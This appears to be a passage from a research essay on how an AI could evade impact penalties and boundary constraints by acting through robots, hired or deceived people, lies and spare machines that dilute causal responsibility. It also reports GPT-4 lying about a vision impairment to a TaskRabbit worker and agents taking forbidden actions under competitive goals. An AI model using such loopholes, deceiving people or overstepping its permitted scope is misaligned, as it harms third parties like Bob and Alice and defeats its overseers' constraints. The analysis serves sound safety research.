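A commenter on the post doubted that penalizing an AI for people's reactions would lead it to freeze everybody in place. Freezing everybody is itself an enormous effect, so the AI might instead learn to avoid undue influence, which would be good. The commenter thought the more important conflict was between preventing offsetting and preventing manipulation. The stepwise comparison prevents offsetting but not manipulation, and the inaction baseline does the reverse. Perhaps some combination would prevent both. Turner did not know how to count "stopping humans from having effects" as an effect without creating a strong incentive to offset. If an AI deflects an asteroid,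 everything people do afterwards differs from what would have happened by default, and an AI penalized for all of it would have a reason to offset the effects of the deflection.

The commenter's point probably rules out the crudest kinds of interference, since it is hard to imprison a town without causing other effects that the measure would detect. It works less well against minor interference. If an AI is penalized for whatever Alice does with a truthful answer, it can lower its penalty by giving her an answer too vague to use, which has hardly any other effect for the measure to detect.

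Turner ended the post slightly more pessimistic than before, unable to find a value-free way to distinguish a person who breaks a vase at gunpoint from one who breaks it for a private reason after the AI has acted. The commenter added that the stepwise comparison, as first described, would also let an AI exert its impact through butterfly effects, chains of events too complex for anyone to model. A rumour spreading through a crowd would be one such chain.

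### Influence that the AI already has

Turner next proposed attainable utility preservation, partly to escape this dilemma by measuring what the agent could do instead of what happens in the world. Naiff and Goel note that a subagent doesn't evade the penalty if its builder still controls it. By the same logic, a person who will do what the AI asks adds to the AI's attainable utility, so the AI is penalized for winning that person over.

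But the person may have been willing all along. No published analysis seems to work through this case, so what follows is a derivation from Turner and colleagues' formula. It rests on four assumptions:

- Alice will fell the tree on the third turn after the AI asks, whenever it asks.
- The AI knows this.
- It has no quicker way to get the tree down.
- One auxiliary reward is 1 for every turn on which the tree is down, whoever felled it.

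If the AI asks now, it can expect $\gamma^3/(1-\gamma)$ of this reward, or about 17.1. If it does nothing for a turn, it can still ask on the next one, and it can expect $\gamma^4/(1-\gamma)$, or about 16.3. Without rollouts, the scaled penalty for asking is therefore

$$\frac{\gamma^3-\gamma^4}{\gamma^4} = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma} \approx 0.05.$$

At the discount factor of 0.996 in Turner and colleagues' experiments, the penalty would be 0.004. The AI is penalized for a head start of one turn, and the tree itself adds nothing to the penalty. Alice's speed does not affect the result. Neither does her reliability, provided that the AI gets only one chance to ask and she is as likely to agree next turn as now.

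If Alice instead ignored the AI, it would need 60 turns to get the tree down by other means, and its attainable utility would be about 0.9. Winning her over in a single turn would raise this to about 16, for a scaled penalty of nearly 18. The formula therefore heavily penalizes gaining influence over a person but barely penalizes using influence the AI already has.

Rollouts narrow the gap, because they let the AI compare the two futures after the tree has fallen. If a second auxiliary reward gives 1 for every turn on which the tree is *standing*, an AI that kept quiet can still collect it in full, while one that asked can never collect it again. The limit on losing ability therefore covers the felled tree, as long as some auxiliary reward depends on it. The gap remains only for changes that people would undo for the AI as readily as they would make them. For example, Alice might open or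 shut a garden gate on request, with the same short delay. Once she has opened it, an AI that wanted it shut would only have to ask and wait, so it could attain 17.1 instead of 20. For an AI that wanted it open, the figures are reversed. The scaled penalty over both rewards is about 0.16. Moving to the inaction baseline doesn't change this, since Alice was just as obliging at the start.

An AI that controlled a motor on the gate would get similar scores, so none of this is specific to human helpers. Human helpers matter because a widely used AI may start with considerable influence over many people, even though no designer chose this. If their trust later grows through habit or advertising rather than through anything the AI does on a particular turn, a stepwise comparison never penalizes the AI for the increase.

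The weakest assumption is that Alice always complies. Real people refuse, ask why, and grow suspicious of someone who keeps asking for favours. An AI that uses up her goodwill loses the ability to get her to act, and the formula does penalise that loss. The penalty would be largest for requests that people resent, while requests they hardly notice would go unpenalised.

### Evidence that AI systems hire and persuade people

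The grid-world experiments had no room for any of this, because no agent in them can ask anybody for anything.

Real AI systems can get humans to act for them. OpenAI's 2023 *GPT-4 System Card* reports that a version of GPT-4 under test got a worker on the errand site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out machines. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. A fuller account by the testers, ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example*, shows that they had told the model to hire a human, that a researcher did its browsing and gave it a hint, and that the last CAPTCHA had probably expired before the answer could be used.

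AI agents can now hire people through RentAHuman, a marketplace built for that purpose, which opened on 1 February 2026. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* explains that people list their skills and hourly rates, and agents pay them in cryptocurrency to make deliveries, take photographs or attend events. According to the platform's own count, reported in JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), more than 776,000 people had signed up by July. The agents usually work for a company or a developer, so there tends to be a human customer behind the request.

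Sign-ups are a poor guide to how much hiring goes on. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) describes a reporter earning nothing in two days on the site that February. The company's profile at Y Combinator, a start-up investor, lists live deployments, including data collection for robotics firms and a laundromat managed by an AI, but this is the company's own description and gives no figures. An AI could still use the site to advertise an errand such as fetching a parcel.

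An AI can sometimes get people to act without paying them. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 adults in the UK. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as facial recognition and pig welfare. Most participants then had a text conversation with a leading AI model instructed to get them to sign without revealing that aim. A control group talked to an AI about a neutral topic, such as recycling. The conversations lasted seven minutes on average. To sign, participants had to enter their names and email addresses on a separate website, and the researchers counted only those who finished.

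In the first experiment, run in September 2025, the conversation raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points over the control group. In the second, run in March 2026, the increase was 19.7 points. The conversation had a smaller effect on donations. In the first experiment, participants gave the organisation behind the petition an extra 4.9% of a bonus they had earned, about eight pence on average.

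The increase in signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. This fits the derivation about existing influence fairly well, since the AI was mostly getting willing people to act. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that collected the most signatures. A penalty that measured the AI's influence by people's beliefs could therefore miss much of what the AI got them to do.

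However, signing a petition is easy, and the researchers paid participants to take part in the conversation. They caution that the effects might not extend to more demanding acts, and that it may be hard to hold people's attention outside a paid survey. Felling a tree is much more demanding than signing a petition, and entering a neighbour's house is more demanding still.

A comparison with professional fundraisers suggests the effect is large by human standards. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Relative to a control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6% of the bonus and the AI by 21.3%. About four and a half months later, the researchers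 gave the same people another chance to donate and could no longer detect an effect of either.

In each of these tests, someone had told the model to hire or persuade people, and no published case seems to show an AI turning to people to keep an impact penalty low. The fading of the effect is also less reassuring than it looks, because Alice has to stay persuaded only long enough to cut down the tree.

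## Whether boundary constraints have the same gap

Attainable utility preservation can miss a robot or a willing neighbour because it measures what the AI could do. A boundary constraint instead concerns what happens to the person it protects. If Bob's parcel leaves his house without his agreement, his boundary has failed, whoever carried the parcel out. Boundaries therefore seem much harder to evade by delegation, but whether they are depends on how one defines an intrusion and what the AI has to do about it.

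### Infiltration

*«Boundaries», Part 3a* (Critch, 2022) divides the state of the world at each moment into four parts. The inside, $V$ (for "viscera"), is what the protected system keeps behind its boundary. The boundary consists of the system's actions, $A$, which the inside mostly controls, and its perceptions, $P$, which the outside mostly controls. The environment, $E$, is everything else. For Bob's household, the inside includes Bob's thoughts and the parcel. The perceptions include what comes in through the windows, the letterbox and the doorbell, and the actions include what Bob says and hands out at the door.

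If the boundary were perfect, the outside could affect the inside only through the perceptions. Someone who knew the household's inside, actions and perceptions could then predict its next inside and actions as well as anyone could, and knowing the environment too would not help. *Infiltration* measures how much it does help:

$$\text{Infil} = \operatorname*{Agg}_{t \ge 0}\; \text{Mut}\bigl((V_{t+1}, A_{t+1});\, E_t \mid V_t, A_t, P_t\bigr).$$

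Mut is conditional mutual information. Here it measures how much knowing $E_t$ reduces uncertainty, in bits, about the household's next inside and actions for someone who already knows $V_t$, $A_t$ and $P_t$. Agg combines the results for all the turns, for example by averaging them or taking the largest. Critch also defines *exfiltration*, roughly a loss of privacy, in which information leaks out of the system without passing through its actions.

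Suppose a robot with a key waits outside a house and flips a fair coin that nobody inside can see. On heads it takes the parcel on the next turn, and on tails it goes away. Knowing everything about the household leaves one bit of uncertainty about whether the parcel will still be there, and knowing the coin's result removes it, so infiltration on that turn is 1.

Now suppose Bob has decided to give the parcel away if the coin shows heads, and the AI shows him the coin through the window. The result is then part of his perceptions, and the environment adds nothing beyond them. Infiltration is therefore 0, although the parcel leaves the house just as often.

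The choice of Agg matters more than it may seem. A one-bit burglary on one turn in a hundred gives an average of only 0.01, but a maximum of 1. Mutual information also depends on how uncertain the burglary was. If the robot takes the parcel with probability $p$, infiltration on that turn is

$$-p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

which is 1 when $p$ is 0.5, about 0.47 when it is 0.9, and 0 when the robot is certain to come. Critch leaves open which probabilities to use, so designers could assume some chance that the robot stays away. But an AI that used its own accurate forecasts would find no infiltration in a burglary that it had made certain.

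### Piercing as a failure of prediction

A comment on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, which *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* attributes to davidad, offers a related definition that uses two models of the household. The bounded model lets the outside affect the inside only through the perceptions. The augmented model divides the world into the same parts but lets influences cross the boundary in any way. An intruder *pierces* the boundary if its act raises the bounded model's prediction error, relative to that of the best augmented model, above what it would have been without the act.

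The two definitions coincide if we score each prediction by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, and both models fit the true probabilities as well as they can. The gap between their average errors is then exactly Critch's conditional mutual information. But if the bounded model keeps the probabilities it learned in ordinary times, its errors also reveal the robot that is certain to come. A model that gives theft a 1% probability on each turn has an error of $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6 bits, when a theft happens, even if the robot's builder knew it would.

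In the same comment, davidad applied the definition to a reader's questions. Enclosing someone's house in concrete while they are inside probably pierces their boundary, because people can normally walk out to the street. Withholding a cure from a dying person definitely doesn't, since davidad does not count omitting a benefit as a counterfactual impact. Destroying all of someone's food sources almost surely doesn't either, so davidad would add a few positive goals, such as clean water, food and a breathable atmosphere.

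An AI can therefore do great harm without crossing a boundary or using an intermediary. A commenter on the compilation gives the example of an AI that automates the entire economy, waits until people can no longer run it themselves, and then stops maintaining it. The ban on piercing boundaries wouldn't cover this case, though the positive goals might if they included keeping people supplied.

### Why delegation seems useless

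Neither definition depends on who or what the intruder is. In the formula for Bob's household, the AI, its robot, the rolling cart and Alice are all part of $E$. The same change to the inside, with the same probabilities, gives the same infiltration whichever of them causes it. An AI that has to keep infiltration low therefore gains nothing by getting somebody else to intrude. Making the robot independent, which got around an agent-indexed penalty, doesn't help either, because infiltration doesn't depend on what the AI can do.

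The argument is right about the measurement, but a measurement alone doesn't determine what the AI should do. Designers have to add an instruction, and natural candidates include "keep intrusion low", "do not intrude yourself" and "do not cause intrusion". These agree when the AI breaks into the house alone, but they can differ when something or somebody else goes in.

### Keep intrusion low

This instruction stops the AI from sending a robot, but it also gives the AI a reason to prevent intrusions it had no part in. If Alice decides on her own to take the parcel, infiltration rises just as much as if the AI had sent her. The AI then has to police everyone, which is a broader form of the interference that impact penalties can cause.

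Some researchers want an AI to minimise boundary violations. *Boundaries for formalizing an MVP morality* (MVP stands for "minimum viable product") quotes davidad's proposal for a "night watchman", an AI more powerful than any other that guarantees basic security and does nothing else. Its utility is the lowest score of any citizen, based on how much their boundaries are violated or how far they fall short of basic natural resources. No violation scores 0, and violations score below 0. Chris Lakin, who wrote the post, disagreed with having an AI minimise violations in this way.

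Taking the minimum lets the night watchman violate one citizen's boundaries without penalty when another citizen suffers a worse violation, which davidad presumably did not intend. If one citizen suffers a violation of −5 that the night watchman can't prevent, the minimum is at most −5 whatever happens to Bob, so the night watchman could burgle Bob, a violation of −3, without lowering its utility. Adding up the violations would avoid this, but it would also justify locking Alice in her house whenever that intruded on her less than her errand would intrude on Bob.

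The AI might have gentler options. *Protecting agent boundaries* gives three ways to prevent someone from stabbing a cat with a sword: removing swords, keeping them away from cats, or giving cats thicker skin. For Bob, the equivalent of thicker skin is a better lock, which intrudes on nobody. But a commenter worried that people would use defensive powers to strike inside other people's boundaries, as they have with nearly all weapons. Lakin shared the worry, though he thought encryption was an exception.

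Recent proposals for night watchmen show how much policing the job might require. Eric Neyman's *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025) proposes an artificial superintelligence (ASI) that prevents invasions, large-scale bioterrorism and the creation of rival superintelligences it can't trust. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the ASI would first warn Russia and then, if necessary, destroy the weapons without injuring anyone. To prevent rivals, it would stop or audit other countries' training runs. Neyman would leave isolated murders to national governments, which limits the policing but means the ASI would not prevent small intrusions such as the one involving Bob's parcel.

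Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) extends the idea to other star systems. Each probe would carry a night watchman that keeps a decisive advantage over the colony, monitors its industry and new AIs, and can audit its use of computing power. Forethought accepts that this is extensive surveillance and would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the night watchman would enforce only a narrow code. Both proposals deal with third parties explicitly, but by giving the AI power over them, which an AI that only fetches parcels should not need.

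### Do not intrude yourself

The philosopher Robert Nozick, who popularised the idea of a night-watchman state, treated rights as constraints on how each of us may treat other people, rather than as a good to promote overall. On his view, one may not violate Alice's rights even to prevent several worse violations, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* explains. Rawling's *Deontology* contrasts this with consequentialism, under which a person may be morally required to kill an innocent if that is the only way to minimise such killings.

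For an AI, a constraint of Nozick's kind would be "do not intrude yourself". This removes the reason to police everyone, because Alice's intrusions are not the AI's. But it also permits the robot's intrusion, which isn't the AI's either unless a further rule attributes it to the AI. People usually apply such a rule without noticing, and would call someone a burglar for sending a robot into Bob's house. A formal constraint that covers only the AI's own movements lacks that rule.

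Some guidance for present-day AI is a weaker version of this instruction. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's guidelines for its model Claude, which generally treat direct harm as worse than harm that the model facilitates through a third party's free actions. Under these guidelines, harm that the model facilitates through Alice still counts against it, but less than direct harm would. It isn't obvious that harm done through a robot would also count for less.

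A formula in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* is stricter about whose limits apply. It allows a behaviour only if every relevant party permits it, including any agents that delegated the task and outside authorities whose rules apply. If Bob or the law against burglary counts as a relevant party, the AI may not enter the house. But the formula restricts the agent's own behaviours, so somebody still has to decide whether to forbid building a robot that will enter.

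### Do not cause intrusion

The word "cause" in davidad's definition suggests a middle position. The AI would be responsible for intrusions that happen because of it, including those by its robot, but not for crimes Alice commits on her own. To apply this, we have to know what would have happened otherwise, which brings back the baseline problem.

A stepwise baseline fails here as it did for impact penalties, because if the robot enters the house while the AI stands still, the AI counts as having caused nothing. Compared with a world in which the AI never acted, however, it has caused the whole intrusion.

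Other people's intrusions complicate the comparison further. In davidad's example, adding more concrete around someone who is already effectively imprisoned causes no additional prediction error, so it isn't a further piercing. An AI might therefore wait for somebody else to do the damage and then build on it. Similarly, if two AIs each send a robot for the parcel, it would disappear even if one robot stayed at home, so on a simple counterfactual test neither AI caused the loss. Judging such cases requires a proper theory of causal responsibility, which the definition of a boundary does not supply.

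The table shows how each instruction applies to the five test cases, assuming that Bob's boundary covers his property and that Alice's taking the parcel counts as an intrusion. The last column compares the outcome with what would have happened if the AI had never acted.

| Case | Keep intrusion low | Do not intrude yourself | Do not cause intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | Forbidden | Allowed if the robot counts as separate | Forbidden |
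| Rolling cart | Forbidden | Allowed if only the AI's own body counts | Forbidden |
| Deceived neighbour | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Hired neighbour | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden, unless Alice would have gone unpaid |
| Informed neighbour | Forbidden, and the AI should try to stop Alice | Allowed | Forbidden if Alice would not have gone without the answer |

If the last column compared each case with the AI doing nothing on the turn of entry, all five would be allowed. None of the instructions distinguishes the lie from the truthful answer when each is necessary for Alice to go in. "Do not cause intrusion" comes closest to an acceptable rule, but it would make the AI hesitate to answer many ordinary questions, since people can misuse almost any fact.

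Giving the truthful answer might be wrong for another reason. If the AI learned where the parcel was by looking through Bob's walls, the information left the house without any action by Bob. This is exfiltration, and a constraint against it could forbid the AI to obtain the answer that way. If Bob mentioned the location on the telephone, the information left through his own action, and the constraint would not determine whether repeating his remark to Alice was wrong.

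### Why talking does not count as intruding

On both definitions, the AI usually doesn't intrude on Alice when it manipulates her by lying. Extending the rule to protect everybody's boundary, rather than just Bob's, therefore usually wouldn't rule out the lie.

A message reaches Alice through her perceptions, which Critch's formula takes as known. Its contents therefore add nothing to infiltration, whether or not they are true. If the AI falsely tells her that Bob wants the parcel fetched, infiltration across her boundary is 0, as it would be if Bob had asked.

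In the comment, davidad reaches much the same result. Ordinary speech doesn't pierce a boundary, because it uses the normal flow of information through the senses. A sound would pierce it only by causing damage or by going beyond the conditions under which the model of a person works, as some extreme stimuli might. Exploiting someone's habits doesn't pierce it either, unless someone has corrupted those habits first. For example, offering a person a bad trade that an advertisement they just saw will lead them to accept is definitely not a violation. So if Alice has a habit of doing favours for neighbours, an AI can use it without intruding on her.

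The AI might not need Alice. It could ring Bob, say the parcel contains a dangerous battery, and tell him to hand it to the courier outside. Bob then carries the parcel out himself. The lie enters through his perceptions and the parcel leaves through his actions, so infiltration is 0 and none of the three instructions forbids the call. A boundary constraint that ignores lies is therefore weak even without a third party.

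A commenter on *Agent membranes* found the same problem in biology. A cell generally lets viruses in, much as it lets in nutrients, so they don't have to break through its membrane. The commenter asked how to tell viruses from nutrients without referring to what the cell prefers. This is a serious difficulty for the whole approach, because Critch and Lakin both value boundaries as a way to protect people without specifying their preferences.

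Davidad was less sure about showing somebody an advertisement, and answered that it might pierce a boundary if it went beyond the normal range of human interactions. But advertising within that range is already pretty bad, and davidad called this a weak point of the concept that needs additional criteria for psychological harm. One suggestion is to forbid autonomous superhuman systems to communicate with humans at all. Supervisory AIs of about human ability, isolated from the outside world, would examine each proposed action and could reject any they could interpret as a meaningful message.

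Such a ban would stop the AI from deceiving, hiring or informing Alice, and also from warning her about a gas leak. A reader replied that the ban was unlikely to be adopted, because countries were already using AI systems as weapons in economic warfare and advertisers had a direct incentive to violate people's boundaries. A superhuman system might also get around the ban by finding signals that people respond to but that supervisors with human-level ability fail to recognise as messages. The ban would cover only superhuman systems, although a present-day model has already raised more money in text conversations than professional canvassers did.

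The other suggestion was a criterion for deception that compares what someone believes with the facts. This could distinguish the deceived Alice from the informed one, which none of the three instructions does. But davidad noted that it requires treating human mental states as beliefs about the world, which is not a completely accurate description of the mind. It also wouldn't cover the hired Alice, who knows the truth.

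A comment on Abram Demski's *Agent boundaries aren't Markov blankets* (2023) comes closer to the problem of delegation. The commenter expected a misaligned superintelligence to use rhetoric to get people to do its dishonourable work, and suggested mapping which agents influence which people. If a group of people acting together grew rapidly, investigators might trace it back to whoever started it. Such a map would show the deceived Alice as under the AI's influence. It would have to be very precise to exclude someone who had merely asked the AI a question, and the commenter didn't say how to draw it.

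### Crossings that people agree to

People often let others across their boundaries, so a workable rule also needs an account of consent. Critch gives the example of two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, that open their membranes to exchange DNA. If Bailey's own decision rule leads it to open its membrane, Alex has crossed Bailey's boundary without violating it. Similarly, in Nozick's theory, each person has a right not to be hit on the nose but can waive it by agreeing to a boxing match.

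*What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* gives the example of a patient who agrees to have a surgeon cut out a tumour. A simple boundary-protecting AI might stop the operation. Critch's idea for "boundary protocols" would allow such crossings, and davidad thought it would be strictly better than boundaries alone if it worked, but could not see how to fill in the mathematics. Without such protocols, the problem is worst for an AI told to "keep intrusion low", because it would have a reason to stop every surgeon.

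Consent also makes the weakness about speech more important. If an ordinary lie leaves Bailey's decision rule intact, consent obtained by a lie seems to count as consent. The AI could then lie to persuade Bob to let the robot in, and the robot's entry would not violate any of the three instructions. Alice's mistake is different, since she believes that Bob has consented when he hasn't. Her belief may excuse her entry but doesn't authorise it.

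Another commenter on *Agent membranes* argued that any definition of a boundary will be either too narrow or too wide. If it is narrow, there will be easy ways to torture or destroy someone without piercing their boundary. If it is wide enough to prevent that, people will pierce each other's boundaries constantly and everything will depend on implied consent, so the boundary will be useless. As another reader said, this is probably too strong a claim about every possible definition, because the commenter didn't prove it, but it describes the known definitions fairly well.

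### A limited scope of work

Another of Critch's ideas bears more directly on delegation. Many jobs come with a scope as well as a goal, and the scope limits how the worker may achieve the goal. An electrician may enter a customer's home to make agreed repairs, but may not sneak in later to unplug a heater, even if this would prevent an electrical fault. Critch would like AI systems to accept similar limits, and thinks it would be a mistake to merge the goal and the scope into a single quantity to maximise.

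In one variation, the electrician modifies a thermostat so that it emails the customer's mother from the customer's account. Even if the email only asks her to bring some wire cutters, the electrician has gone beyond the job. This resembles the case of the deceived neighbour, because the electrician gets the mother's help by misleading her about who is asking. A rule about scope forbids this, and applying it doesn't require deciding whether the mother acted freely or whether the email pierced her boundary.

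For the parcel, a scope might allow the AI to collect whatever people have left outside for it, and to use its own wheels and the public road. Building robots, hiring neighbours and discussing the contents of other people's houses would be outside that scope. Of the ideas in this section, setting a scope is the most practical defence against an AI that builds a robot or pays a helper. However, someone has to decide in advance which methods the job requires, and an AI with a very open-ended job would need a very wide scope.

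Recent experiments with language-model agents suggest that a scope also needs outside enforcement. In *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026), agents on shared computer systems had technical permission to do more than anyone had delegated to them. They took a forbidden action only when it was listed among their options. When it was listed, a competitive objective led them to take it, and they did so more often when the payoff was stated. Some newer models declined, but not reliably, and for reasons other than scope.

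Enforcing the limit outside the model removed the harm caused by crossing it. But an agent could still misreport its own state while staying within its scope, and *Permitted but Unauthorized* concludes that a boundary can hold without the system being safe. Similarly, an AI could stay out of Bob's house and still lie to Alice.

Agents also seem to find limits on communication harder than limits on file operations. When *BARC-Bench* (2026) tested them on harmless-looking requests with risky consequences, all the models judged the file boundaries more consistently. They often complied with requests that broke social norms, especially about personal information. In 41% to 50% of the unsafe runs that the researchers classified, depending on the model, the agent had retrieved the relevant boundary but failed to apply it. So telling an AI that Bob's affairs are private may not be enough to keep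 it from discussing them with Alice.

Choudhury and colleagues propose a rule that protects third parties more directly. An agent may act freely within its own task, but it may help another agent outside that task only if a check shows that the change harms nobody except possibly the agent it is helping. They prove that every change the rule allows is harmless to everyone else, provided the check is sound. Like a boundary measure, the check is based on the effect on the third party, and it applies even when one agent acts as a favour to another. But the proof covers each change only on its own, and it assumes that the rule governs every agent, whereas Alice is not bound by it.

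### Whether the robot is part of the AI

"Do not intrude yourself" would also cover the robot if the robot fell inside the AI's own boundary. Critch makes a suggestive remark about this when comparing boundaries with functional decision theory, a theory of rational choice by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. An agent that follows this theory counts every part of the world that runs the same function as "itself", and draws its boundary around all of it. For instance, two exact copies facing the same choice will choose alike, so Critch would treat them as a single organism for that decision.

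By this reasoning, an AI that sent a copy of itself into Bob's house would be entering the house. But the AI could easily build something that isn't a copy. A robot that follows a fixed route to the cupboard runs a much simpler function than its builder, and Alice does not run the AI's function at all. The rule would give the AI a reason to build helpers that run different functions from its own. Critch also leaves open how to decide whether two programs run essentially the same function, and says the theory moves the question of where to draw boundaries from physical space into the space of possible algorithms.

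Information flow also doesn't determine which system is the agent that must not intrude. Critch's boundary is an approximate version of a *Markov blanket*, a set of variables that separates two parts of a system so that, once we know those variables, neither part tells us anything more about the other. One can draw such a blanket around the AI, another around the robot, and a third around both. If it is drawn around both, the robot's camera is an additional sense organ of the pair.

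Demski's post raises a more basic objection, credited to Sam Eisenstat. Suppose a model describes the world as small regions of space at particular times, and a grasshopper may jump left or right depending on what it senses. No fixed set of regions contains all of the grasshopper and nothing else, because the right set depends on which way it jumps. The same is true of the robot, and of Bob when he goes for a walk. A model could already have a variable for Bob wherever he goes, but then his boundary would be an input to the model, and the blanket would not have helped to find it.

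A commenter replied that the objection applies only to blankets made of fixed points in a causal diagram. A blanket can also consist of quantities such as the temperature of Bob's skin, wherever he is. Demski accepted this and withdrew the objection. According to Demski, Eisenstat was also somewhat satisfied, but noted that such quantities may not fit into a causal diagram. A boundary constraint needs causal direction to distinguish perceptions from actions, and so to treat ringing Bob's doorbell differently from breaking down his door.

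Even when causal direction is considered, the distinction isn't always clear. In the comments on Critch's post, the researcher Scott Garrabrant objected that both sides, or neither, may seem to control some parts of a boundary. For example, Bob can lock his front door, and Alice, who has a key, can unlock it. Critch suggested assigning each feature to whichever side controls it more, using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. This would assign the door to one of them, but whether Alice may use her key depends on what she and Bob agreed when he gave it to her.

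*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) presents an algorithm for finding boundaries that move. It labels each observed element as part of the object, the blanket or the environment, and lets the labels change over time. An element must belong to the blanket before it can pass from the object to the environment. This largely answers the grasshopper objection in principle, though finding Markov blankets is computationally hard even when nothing moves.

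This flexibility may be a drawback for a constraint against intrusion. If a robot carries a parcel out through the front door, the parcel could pass from the inside to the blanket and then to the environment, and the algorithm could relabel it correctly at each step. The algorithm would then have tracked Bob's changing boundary accurately without detecting a violation.

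## Charging an agent for effects it causes through others

A boundary measure can show that a parcel left Bob's house without his agreement, but a rule for the AI must also determine whether the AI is responsible. The simplest such rule ignores the intermediary and holds an agent responsible for whatever would not have happened but for its conduct. Lawyers use this *but-for test* to decide whether an act caused an injury. It is also the natural way to read the instruction "do not cause intrusion", and it can be applied without defining what counts as a subagent.

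### Two robots for one parcel

Suppose the AI sends two robots to the house, a minute apart. The first takes the parcel, and the second finds an empty cupboard. As in the case of two AIs that each send a robot, the parcel would have been taken even if either robot had stayed behind, so by the but-for test neither robot caused the loss. Nor did either of the AI's decisions to send a robot, if we examine them one at a time. An AI could therefore escape the charge for a burglary by arranging a second one as a backup.

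Chockler and Halpern use a well-known philosophical version of this case in *Responsibility and Blame*, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it otherwise. Their fix, taken from earlier work by Halpern and Judea Pearl, is to look for a *contingency*, a set of changes to other facts under which the outcome would depend on the act. If the second robot had stayed in the workshop, the loss would have depended on the first robot, so the first robot is a cause.

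On its own, this would make the second robot's trip a cause too, since the trip would have been decisive if the first robot had stayed behind. Chockler and Halpern use a *structural model*, a list of variables with an equation for how each depends on the others, and add a condition that rules this out. The act must still produce the outcome under the contingency when any of the steps in between are held at their actual values. The second robot actually came away with nothing. If we hold that fixed, its trip doesn't remove the parcel even without the first robot, so the trip is not a cause.

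### How responsible is one vote?

Contingencies also give a measure of how much an act mattered. Let $N$ be the smallest number of changes needed before the outcome depends on the act. The act's *degree of responsibility* is

$$\frac{1}{N+1},$$

or 0 if the act is not a cause at all. In an election that a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, no single vote is decisive. Five other voters would have to switch sides, making it 6 to 5, before the remaining vote could change the result. Each voter's degree of responsibility is therefore 1/6. If the result really was 6 to 5, every vote for the winner was already decisive, $N$ is 0, and each of those voters has a degree of 1. At 1001 to 0 the figure is 1/501.

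The first robot has a degree of 1/2, because it becomes decisive after one change, keeping the second robot at home. This result depends on which contingencies the model allows. If the model allows the second robot to enter alone and still leave without the parcel, the first robot is decisive with no changes and its degree is 1. Chockler and Halpern suggest that one might exclude such a far-fetched combination.

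People seem to divide responsibility in a roughly similar way. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of research on how people explain things, describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which groups played a triangle-counting game. Chockler and Halpern's model predicted participants' judgements better than a simple counterfactual test.

### Spreading an intrusion over many machines

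The voters could just as well be robots. Suppose Bob's parcel is so heavy that six small robots have to pull it together. If the AI sends exactly six, each is decisive and has a degree of 1. If it sends eleven, each has a degree of 1/6. In general, when $n$ robots go and $m$ are enough, each one's degree is

$$\frac{1}{n-m+1}.$$

With 105 robots this is 1/100. A rule that looked at each machine separately and ignored small shares would soon ignore the whole burglary.

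Spare robots needn't look suspicious either. Chockler and Halpern propose the same quantity as a measure of fault tolerance, since no single component of a reliable system is critical. An AI that added spare robots only to make its plan reliable would still dilute the shares of responsibility.

One could charge the AI the sum of its robots' shares. The total is 6 for six robots, about 1.8 for eleven and 1.05 for 105, so it falls as the AI adds spares but never drops below 1. Charging the AI for the decision to build the robots is simpler. Without that decision, there would be no robots and the parcel would have stayed where it was, so the decision has a degree of 1 no matter how many robots the AI builds. But this works only if the model treats the decision as a single event. If the AI builds 105 robots in 105 separate acts, and the model gives each act its own variable, each act gets the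 same 1/100 as the robot it produced.

Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, keep the total fixed by using the Shapley value, which averages what each participant adds over every order in which the participants might join. In their example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction and neither brakes, so they crash. Had the first car braked, it would have failed to stop with probability 0.2; the second would have failed with probability 0.6. If both had braked, the chance of a crash would have been $0.2 \times 0.6$, or 0.12. The first car's refusal to brake raises the risk from 0.12 to 0.6 if the second car brakes, and from 0.2 to 1 if it doesn't. The average of the two increases is

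$$\tfrac12(0.6-0.12)+\tfrac12(1-0.2)=0.64.$$

By the same method, the second car's share is 0.24. The two shares add up to 0.88, the part of the risk that the cars could have avoided.

Adding robots can't reduce this total, but a longer chain of helpers can reduce the AI's share of it. If the parcel leaves only when the AI asks and Alice agrees, each of them gets 1/2. If the AI asks a friend of Alice's to ask her, each of the three gets 1/3. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives everyone in such a chain a degree of responsibility of 1, because the parcel would stay if any one of them didn't act. Neither measure is safe for charging a builder unless designers also decide whose shares to add together.

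### One action or the whole policy

Charging the AI for its decision to build also leaves open what would have happened next if it had decided otherwise. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) describes an assassin who poisons a diner's water and would have poisoned it a moment later had it still been clean. If we change only the first act, the assassin acts again and the diner still dies, so the first poisoning is not a but-for cause by itself. On Chockler and Halpern's measure, the assassin's own backup plan cuts the assassin's responsibility from 1 to 1/2. Triantafyllou and colleagues restore it to 1 by not counting an agent's own contingent actions, so an agent can't reduce its responsibility by having a backup plan.

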